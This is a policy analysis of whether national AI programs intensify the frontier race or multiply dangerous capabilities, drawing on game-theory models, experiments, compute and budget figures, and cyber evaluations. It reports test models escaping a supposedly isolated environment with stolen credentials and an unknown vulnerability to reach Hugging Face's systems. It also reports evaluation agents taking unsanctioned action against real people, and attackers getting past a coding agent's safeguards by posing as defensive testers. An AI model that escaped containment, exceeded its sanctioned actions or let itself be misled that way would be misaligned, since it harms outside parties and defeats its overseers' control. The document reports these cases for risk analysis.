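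Trust is the stag hunt that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Subversion is the most relevant to new national programs, because in it a weaker state takes advantage of a stronger one's caution.

This example uses the author's own calculations, again based on the formulas that Roussel and colleagues give. Suppose that the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale), and losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states paused. But the laggard does better to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader still prefers to pause, so disaster occurs only if the laggard wins and then loses control. The overall chance of this is about 6 percent.

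If the laggard closes half the gap, pausing becomes too risky for the leader. Both states race, and the chance of disaster rises to 15 percent. As in the 2013 model, a rival that catches up makes the leader less careful. But here a laggard that is still well behind is also dangerous, because it might win while the leader waits.

Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a pause, but they infer this from Armstrong and colleagues' result and have not worked it out. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would favour a pause. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which his successor has since rescinded.

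Fudenberg and Koh find similar behaviour in their model of two firms. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. In one equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes some distance beyond the safe level and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. The follower's racing adds no danger until it draws level, because the leader's AI is still the most advanced. When the risk of disaster is high enough, this kind of restraint is an equilibrium, but a permanent race is not.

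*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It concludes that a greater risk of shared catastrophe deters no one and even widens the range of conditions in which competitors rush to deploy an AI that they expect to do more harm than good. In the Harris School's account of a similar result, Dziuda explains that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they raced, so they may as well try to win.

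The disagreement is about whether a competitor can reduce the danger by holding back. Restraint gains it little if its rival will deploy an unsafe system anyway, but a pause directly lowers the risk if it controls the frontier, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An additional contestant near the front weakens the leader's control, which makes the more pessimistic model, where restraint gains little, more realistic. A contestant far behind has this effect only if it could overtake the leader during a pause.

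### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant played a company competing against one other company.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more money in that round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front then won a prize, but it might suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to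 a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han announced two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

The findings about competition came from later, exploratory analysis. The strongest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In a level race, if a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which gives the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect of position was barely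 statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The experiment also differs from the formal models in that a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risks, so players never had to consider a disaster that would affect everyone. And every game had two players, so the experiment cannot show what effect adding a third would have.

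In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and added versions with three to five players. The seven models they compared differed widely in two-player games. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people.

The tests of larger groups mainly used two small OpenAI models, in 180 races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. This is only weak evidence against an effect of group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with it.

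Falling behind had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. But when the researchers told it to act like someone more comfortable with risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because a player that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and is therefore more likely to be in front. The same problem affects any comparison of leaders and laggards in the real world.

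Such models also probably do not always keep track of the game correctly. When Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not run the full test on the seven models in their main comparison.

### From firms and volunteers to states

The people in the experiment decided alone, for small stakes, in a short online game, whereas governments have advisers, rival ministries and elections. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party may care more about the next election than about its country's long-term interest, which a model of two rational states cannot capture. The tendency to answer one risky move with another is the finding most likely to apply to governments, since in the missile race a government hurried because it believed its rival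 was ahead. But the experiment cannot show how strongly a government would react.

None of these formal models varies the number of competing states. Armstrong, Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues vary the number of competitors, but their competitors are teams or firms. Emery-Xu, Roussel and their colleagues model states, but only two. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND, also includes only two states. In its model, countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI and that governments can direct their companies' choices. The second assumption fits a state laboratory better than the American industry.

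States may be more cautious than firms because a company in these models counts only its own lost profits, while a government also has reason to care about what a disaster would do to its citizens. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if competitors take such losses into account. But a government may also fear defeat more than a company fears losing market share. In the 2013 model, this corresponds to higher enmity, which reduces safety for a given lead.

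Enmity in this sense measures how much a country loses when another succeeds, even if the two are not hostile. A country that expects the leader to cut off its access loses more than one that expects to share the benefits. The American order of June 2026 probably increased that loss for allies. An ally close to the frontier would have had more reason to cut corners on safety after the order than before it. Reliable access would have the opposite effect, which gives Washington a safety reason to offer it as well as a commercial one.

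How quickly a country could come close to the leader depends on where its progress comes from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leading country and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there would be less left to copy as the gap closed. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures again describe a scenario, but they suggest that a program built mainly on other people's methods puts less pressure on the leader than its lag in months implies. They also suggest that a large increase in a follower's own compute should worry the leader more than another model adapted from published work.

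## How far national programs are from the frontier

As far as outsiders can tell, no national program is competing in the AI race yet. There is no public sign that one has made OpenAI, Anthropic or their Chinese rivals work faster or less carefully. Such an effect would be hard to see, because companies rarely explain why they shortened a test. A program's distance from the frontier is easier to estimate, and it matters because in the simplest theoretical models of a race, an entrant far behind has no effect.

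### What governments have built so far

About 40 percent of the model projects on CNAS's list are national models that governments have trained from scratch, and all of these lag far behind the frontier. Roughly two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, at least 40 times as many.

Most of the other projects adapted a foreign open-weight model. Meta's Llama is the most common starting point, followed by models from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma. Chinese models were rarely used before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen, while the Chinese developer 01.AI gave Kazakhstan direct technical help with its national model, AlemLLM.

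An adapted model can beat the original in a local language or on a specialised task. But it is unlikely to put pressure on the original's developer, which had the same general abilities first and has usually moved on to a newer version. The adapting team also has to wait for the developer's next release before it can make another large advance.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. More parameters let a model store more of what it learns, but the quality of its training data, the amount of training and the time it gets to reason about a question also matter. Many very large models also use only some of their parameters for each word. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has nearly 90 times as many, yet OLMo gets comparable results on several benchmarks because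 its developers chose and cleaned their training data well. A national model with 70 billion parameters could therefore be much better than its size suggests.

Test scores would be better evidence than size, but CNAS gives none for the models it lists. In its one direct comparison, a translation model from the Swiss canton of Ticino beat a Llama model at a narrow task. An interview by Kostanic (2026) has a harsher headline, *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*. The interviewee, Piotr Sankowski, blames national silos for holding Europe back. Thirty-five separate teams must each pay for data, chips and failed experiments, and none of them can use the combined budget.

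The strongest European model probably comes from a private company. Mistral says its new ML4 will be the most capable open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026). That claim leaves out Chinese models and closed American ones. South Korea has set a similar target, using the leading Chinese open models as its benchmark. Either could meet its target and still be behind the strongest American systems.

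### Who has the compute

Countries other than the United States and China together have about a tenth of the world's AI compute. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the Japanese bank MUFG, shows the EU with less than 5 percent of the world total and the remaining countries with about 5 percent. It uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in AI computing, although they have traditionally been leaders in scientific supercomputing.

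Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on the method of counting. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by a group of AI experts, puts it at about 11 percent instead of the usual 15. It uses Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips and measures them by the power they draw. The forecast assumes that by 2031 China will have 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent, leaving the United States with 69 percent. On those assumptions, Europe's share would be about the same as it is now, even after five years of building data centres.

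A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much one developer can use. The EU's share belongs to universities, cloud companies and public bodies in 27 countries, whereas five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 63 percent in early 2024. The imbalance is even greater in training leading models. Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's database of notable models show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute, although the database omits some national projects.

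Epoch AI notes that the top frontier developers do not use much of the world's AI compute, most of which probably goes to other purposes. A government starting late could therefore train a strong model with far less than America's share, provided it has one very large cluster and is willing to reserve it for training.

South Korea plans a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. If each of South Korea's processors did the work of ten H100s, which is a generous assumption, the cluster would amount to about 0.6 percent of that total. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a serious European project would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, an older design than Vera Rubin, on no more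 than five linked campuses. Amazon alone is adding 2 million Nvidia processors between mid-2026 and mid-2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

### What the frontier costs

The Centre for Future Generations cites an Epoch AI estimate that, from 2027, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. South Korea's planned $3.5 billion and Japan's roughly $6 billion exceed that threshold. The EU has more to spend. At the end of July 2026, the European Commission launched a €30 billion plan for seven large AI computing centres, according to *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

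But a budget that covers one training run does not make a country a frontier developer. The leaders also pay for experiments that fail, for researchers whom rivals want to hire, and for the chips that serve their customers. Then they have to do it all again for the next model. Nvidia expects the five largest cloud companies to make nearly $800 billion in capital investments in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure works out at about $2.2 billion a day, which gives a sense of scale for four public programs:

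| Program | Announced budget | Purpose | Time the five companies take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £1.6 billion | AI firms (£500 million) and a hardware plan (£1.1 billion) | About 1 day |
| South Korea | $3.5 billion | Processors and training data for a frontier model | Less than 2 days |
| Japan | About $6 billion | A model from the Noetra consortium | Less than 3 days |
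| European Union | €30 billion | Seven large computing centres | About 16 days |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the governments, because the cloud companies build mostly to serve paying customers, not to train models. A single frontier developer is a better comparison. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, most of which it has not yet received. Nvidia expects about $40 billion in sales from each gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems. At that price, the roughly $2.9 billion South Korea has set aside for processors would buy about 0.07 gigawatts, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's total. The EU's whole €30 billion would buy less than one gigawatt, with nothing left for buildings or electricity.

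Entry is also getting more expensive. Nvidia's sales per gigawatt were about $18 billion for its Hopper chips and $25 billion for Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin. Computing itself is getting cheaper because each generation does far more work for the same electricity, but a government that wants a data centre as large as the leaders' has to spend more each time.

Determined governments could still close much of this distance. Leicht thinks that countries willing to commit fully plausibly have enough energy, talent and money, and perhaps even the semiconductors. He proposes that middle powers pool $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, a little under a sixth of what the five cloud companies are investing in 2026. He thinks it would be harder to protect such a project from American pressure and from voters who might tire of paying for it.

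### Catching up with last year's model

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls quickly as chips improve and developers learn to use them more efficiently. OLMo's results show how much careful training can save. Running a model is also getting cheaper. Nvidia reported in its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its GB300 systems produced 2.7 times as much output as six months earlier, at a 60 percent lower cost per token (a word or piece of a word). Nvidia has an interest in reporting large gains because it sells these systems, but there is no doubt that efficiency is improving.

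Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a program that buys one large cluster and adds nothing more loses over two-thirds of its share of world compute in a year. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole.

A country can keep improving its AI and still fall behind. Suppose the leader triples its compute every year, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The leader's effective compute, meaning the compute it would have needed to train the same model with the original methods, then grows ninefold a year. A national program that starts with a third of the leader's compute and has access to the same methods, but never buys another chip, increases its effective compute only threefold a year.

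| Year | Leader's compute | Leader's effective compute | Program's effective compute | How far the program is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 6 months |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 3 | 18 months |

After one year, the program's lag has doubled from six months to twelve. It can now train a model as good as the world's best at the start of that year, so its minister could truthfully announce that it had caught up with last year's frontier. If the program tripled its compute every year, as the leader does, it would stay six months behind. To catch up with the leader by the second year, it would need 27 times the compute it started with.

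The real gap could be wider or narrower. Leaders keep some methods secret, which slows their followers, but published research and distillation help followers catch up. Ability does not rise in proportion to compute, so a program with a twenty-seventh of the leader's effective compute might score much higher than a twenty-seventh of the leader's score on a test. The leaders may also be unable to keep up their pace. Epoch AI points out that within a few years they could be using so much of the world's compute that their own supply could grow only as fast as chip production. A country that was still expanding its compute quickly would then start to gain on them.

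A tax office or a hospital may need only a model as good as last year's best, and more countries can afford one every year. That is a good reason for a government to run a modest program, but it has little bearing on how much the leader can slow down for safety without losing its lead.

### Europe's dispute over the frontier

In autumn 2026, European politicians and executives argued publicly about whether to keep trying to catch up with the AI frontier. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, had already set out the choice in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (2024) and warned that the EU's supercomputer network was not suited to building AI models.

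Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, restarted the argument in her State of the Union address in mid-September, when she said that Europeans could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it themselves. Max Junestrand, the head of the Swedish legal AI company Legora, went further, saying that trying to build a competitive frontier laboratory now felt very unrealistic and that Europe should put its resources into using the technology, 观察者网 reports.

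The economic case for this position is that Europe would gain more from quickly putting AI into its factories, laboratories and hospitals than from inventing it. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* makes that case, but adds that Europe must keep several model suppliers in competition, or a few foreign gatekeepers will take most of the gains. Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* also rejects the fear behind the race, arguing that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order. That may be true of an attempt at conquest, but the US order of June 2026 cut Europeans off from two models without any such collapse.

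A more cautious group wants Europe to secure access to foreign models before relying on them. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which independent experts wrote between May and September, calls guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial. It considers both a European frontier project and a guarantee from abroad, but focuses on the guarantee because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Experts consulted by the European Commission similarly found that models behind the frontier are an imperfect substitute for the best ones, and recommended that the EU identify and protect its leverage over the rest of the AI supply chain. Some also wanted the EU to make a few high-risk bets, including on alternatives to current methods.

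The main reply came from Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive. In "Build or surrender", an essay published on 15 October, he called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his three main arguments. The first is that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. The second is that Europe made the same choice with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The third is that if Europeans only build applications on other people's models, they will get the "leftovers" and a large trade deficit.

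Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, wants Europe to own every stage of AI production. He said software companies now pay for AI models with some of the money they used to spend on engineers. If the models are American, that money leaves Europe.

On the same day as Mensch's essay, 59 European founders and scientists published The54's open letter *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026). The signatories complain that Europe competes with a fraction of its rivals' capital and compute. They treat the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are now negotiating, as a deadline because they expect that anything left out of it will not exist before 2035.

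Most of the executives have a commercial stake in the answer. Mistral sells models and plans to raise more capital, while Legora sells an application and benefits from having a choice of other companies' models. Mensch's argument about trade is weaker than it looks because Mistral runs its models on American chips, so a European model would keep the licence fees at home but much of the money would still go to Nvidia. His point about control is stronger, and the events of June support it. But a European model could be some way behind the frontier and still give customers a fallback, which is most of what they need to protect themselves against a cut-off.

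The two sides disagree most about whether Europe could succeed. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold, Mistral's share of it would almost double. Growth that fast can narrow the gap, but Mistral starts from a small base and would have to repeat it several times to catch up. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is also training what it calls a frontier model, which will be open to all of Europe and support every official EU language. Europe has not really chosen whether to try to lead, since the Commission is building the seven computing centres while its president plays down the need to lead.

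### Buying chips from the leaders' supplier

A program too weak to alarm anyone could still affect the race through the chips it buys. The best-known sales figures come from Nvidia itself. In Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said sovereign AI had brought in more than $30 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, over three times as much as the year before. That was about 14 percent of the company's reported revenue of $215.9 billion. Kress later reported that sovereign sales in the three months to July were more than triple those in the same period a year earlier.

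"Sovereign" is Nvidia's label, and it probably covers much more than government programs. Most of these sales go through regional cloud companies, which also rent computing power to private businesses. The main customers in the $30 billion year were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which do not match the list of countries with the most ambitious national models. Nvidia also has reason to advertise this business, since it shows investors that the company does not depend entirely on a few large American companies.

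Sovereign customers' purchases from Nvidia could speed up the leading AI developers by giving Nvidia more money to invest in them and to spend on research. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers, including $10 billion in Anthropic, and spends almost $20 billion a year on research. If sovereign customers had paid for the investments in developers in proportion to their share of Nvidia's sales, they would have contributed about $7 billion.

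But while chips are scarce, sovereign programs are more likely to slow frontier developers slightly than to speed them up. Nvidia says its customers' forecasts imply that sales would double next year, but it expects growth of only about 70 percent because it cannot make enough chips. It expects the shortage to last at least until early 2028. If a ministry cancelled its order, another customer would probably buy the same chips, so Nvidia would have almost as much to invest. The ministry's order does, however, take chips that a frontier developer might have bought, and Kress said that compute, not technology or customer demand, limits these developers' growth.

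Two things could weaken or reverse that effect. First, regional cloud companies can rent out their chips to anyone, and Nvidia reports that the largest American cloud companies already rent from such firms to supplement their own data centres. Some of the computing that Nvidia counts as sovereign may therefore end up serving the leading AI companies. Second, strong demand gives chipmakers a reason to expand. By April 2026, Nvidia's inventory, purchase commitments and advance payments to suppliers came to $145 billion. Once new factories end the shortage, frontier developers will be able to buy chips from them too.

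National programs could also affect the race if its leaders cited them as a reason to hurry, though politicians and executives in Washington can already cite China. Nvidia describes sovereign programs as customers, and attributes frontier developers' demand for computing power to growth in their own users and revenue. If a leading laboratory cited a Korean or European model when it cut short its testing, that would be much better evidence than any sales figure that a national program had joined the race.

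## Whether national programs multiply dangerous capabilities

A national program could be dangerous even if it didn't speed up other developers, because it may put a dangerous capability in one more place. The added danger depends on what the model can do, how well its owner protects it, and what attackers can already get elsewhere.

### What a program might copy

Researchers have measured cyber ability most closely. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Later models have gone further. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports testing OpenAI's models on a simulated network with stronger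 defences than it had used in April and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are closer to what someone who stole the models or a government that owned them could do than to what an ordinary customer can.

AISI has found that models now outperform PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, but less help from experts.

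A program might also produce systems that its staff cannot contain. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its strongest models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) blame OpenAI for disabling safeguards in an environment it had not properly sealed. Either way, a new national laboratory working at this level would have to run similar tests and contain them better than OpenAI did.

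### Four routes from a model to harm

A government might use its own model to attack others, although it does not need one for that. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group got past the safeguards of Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. If a state ran its own model, no supplier could monitor it for misuse or cut off access. This would be the model's main advantage to an attacker, unless the model was also better than anything the state could rent or download.

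Theft is a danger mainly for models that are more capable than those anyone can download. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and defenders might never learn that they needed to prepare. Someone choosing between equally capable models would presumably target the one with the weakest security. Adding a tenth laboratory to nine well-guarded ones would therefore make theft only slightly easier if the tenth were also well guarded, but if it were careless, thieves could get from it the same capabilities the other nine had protected.

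A government might also publish its model's weights, for example to help domestic companies. Hosting sites can later take the files down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that sharing weights is irreversible. Anyone who already has a copy can keep it, change it and pass it on. Defenders at least know what they are facing after a release, which they may not after a theft.

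Finally, a national program could cause an accident. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI is a public body that tests other developers' models, so a country can have this kind of accident without training its own model. More hopefully, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from OpenAI's incident that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers without owning a frontier model.

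### How far the risks add up

Suppose that every national program has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious failure by one of these routes, and that the failures are independent. The 2 percent is an invented figure, since nobody has the data to estimate the real one. The chance that n programs all get through a year safely is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one failure is

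1 − 0.98ⁿ.

That comes to 2 percent for one program, 5.9 percent for three and 18.3 percent for ten. Small risks in many places can add up to a large one, but the result changes a great deal with the assumptions. The other inputs in this table are invented too:

| Assumption about the ten programs | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% risk | 18.3% |
| About half of each program's 2% risk comes from a flaw they all share | 10.5% |
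| Two have a 2% risk and the other eight have 0.1%, all independent | 4.7% |
| All of each program's 2% risk comes from a flaw they share | 2% |

National AI programs differ widely in capability. A mishap with a ministry's translation model is unlikely to endanger anyone outside that ministry, so counting every sovereign AI project as an equal risk would greatly exaggerate the total risk.

Programs also share suppliers, since many of the national models on the CNAS list adapt the same few foreign ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that the original developer cannot make them install a fix. When programs share a flaw, failures occur in fewer years, but those years are much worse. In the last row of the table, all ten programs fail together, yet the average number of failures is the same as in the first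 row, at two per decade for every ten programs.

Experience could lower the risk over time. If all ten programs kept an independent 2 percent annual risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure within ten years would be 87 percent. If each program halved its risk every year by learning from the others, that chance would fall to 33 percent. But a program can only learn from failures it hears about. OpenAI and AISI disclosed their incidents, but a classified laboratory might not. A newcomer could also start with a much higher risk than an experienced developer.

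### Many governments deciding alone

The unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone, also affects the decision to publish a model. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that it arises even among people who want only the common good, if each acts on their own judgement. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder often overpays, having valued the item more than everyone else did.

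Suppose that publishing a certain model would do one unit of net harm, and that each government estimates the effect with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single government would wrongly expect a benefit 16 percent of the time. If five governments could each publish such a model, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. If better testing halved the typical error, the figure for ten would fall to 21 percent.

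Good tests therefore matter at least as much as the number of governments with AI programs. Current tests may not be good enough, since *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests that evaluations are better at revealing dangers than at showing that a model is safe. Finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, but a test may find nothing because it was too weak.

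Developers have already made different decisions about who can use models with strong hacking abilities. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai tested the model with selected security partners, then released it under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

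Two companies kept their strongest cyber tools restricted, but a third, Z.ai, made a comparable tool available to everyone. This doesn't prove that Z.ai was wrong, but it shows that one developer can make a capability public even if others restrict theirs. A national program with a model this strong would be one more developer able to do so. Governments may also have reasons to publish that are unrelated to the common good, such as prestige or support for local industry. The theory leaves these out, so it may understate the problem.

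The published version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes countering the curse with a principle that would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that unilateral action has often been good for the world, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Someone who always waits for general agreement will also miss good opportunities. But the reply is less persuasive about releasing a dangerous model than about most decisions, because nobody can take back the weights if the optimist is wrong. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* also lists milder remedies, such as discussing a decision with the others before acting.

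### What one more model would add

The danger from a new national model depends partly on what attackers already have. If the model is weaker than those anyone can download, few attackers would bother to steal it, and publishing it would add little to what they can already do. If it matches the best closed models, it becomes a new source of abilities that only a handful of companies now control.

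AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times.

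GLM-5.3 then became the strongest open model for cyber work. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares it to the best closed models of half a year earlier. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

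The national models that governments have trained from scratch are all far behind the frontier, so they probably add very little to what an attacker could already do with the open model GLM-5.3. A Korean model that only just met its target of matching the leading Chinese open models would also add little, because attackers could already download equally capable models. One as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra would add more, because nothing comparable is available to download.

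Weak safeguards on a national model would add little danger as long as the model was no more capable than those already freely available. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and none of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM, but the government institutes CAISI and AISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

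If open models continue to trail by about half a year, a stolen national model at today's frontier would give attackers an advantage for roughly that long. This is only an approximation because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, the gap between two release dates does not measure how long an attacker needs to switch models, or how long anyone needs to carry out an attack or put a defence in place. Half a year could be long enough for a criminal group to do serious damage, or for software companies to fix the worst flaws.

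The same comparison may not hold outside cyber security. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. A national laboratory could train a mediocre general model on unusual biological data and make it more dangerous than any free model, but only in biology. A government would therefore need to compare its model with the free ones separately for each dangerous ability.

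People who accept all this still disagree about how much harm an open release does. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become freely available in April. Lambert had based the claim on how little visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert still largely believes that open models speed up existing trouble rather than create a new kind, but admits to being nervous about it. One reason for optimism is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to exploit a flaw in a web browser, but a real attacker would also have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

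### The defensive case for duplication

Defenders also use strong models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that an export order can take the best models away from a state's defenders while its attackers use open models or misuse commercial accounts. On this view, a country that refuses to build dangerous capabilities is still exposed to their use by others.

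There is good evidence that AI helps defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted organisations given Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known of the flaw, and the discovery allowed developers to fix it before anyone exploited it. A government also has systems that foreign researchers are unlikely to check, such as tax software that only its own officials use.

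This is a good argument for having a strong model, but a much weaker one for training it at home. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best systems to prepare before everyone gets similar abilities. A national model a year behind the frontier would arrive after that time had run out. It would find many of the flaws that attackers could already find with a free model, which the government could have downloaded at far lower cost. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a trailing capability provides a minimum level of ability but not parity.

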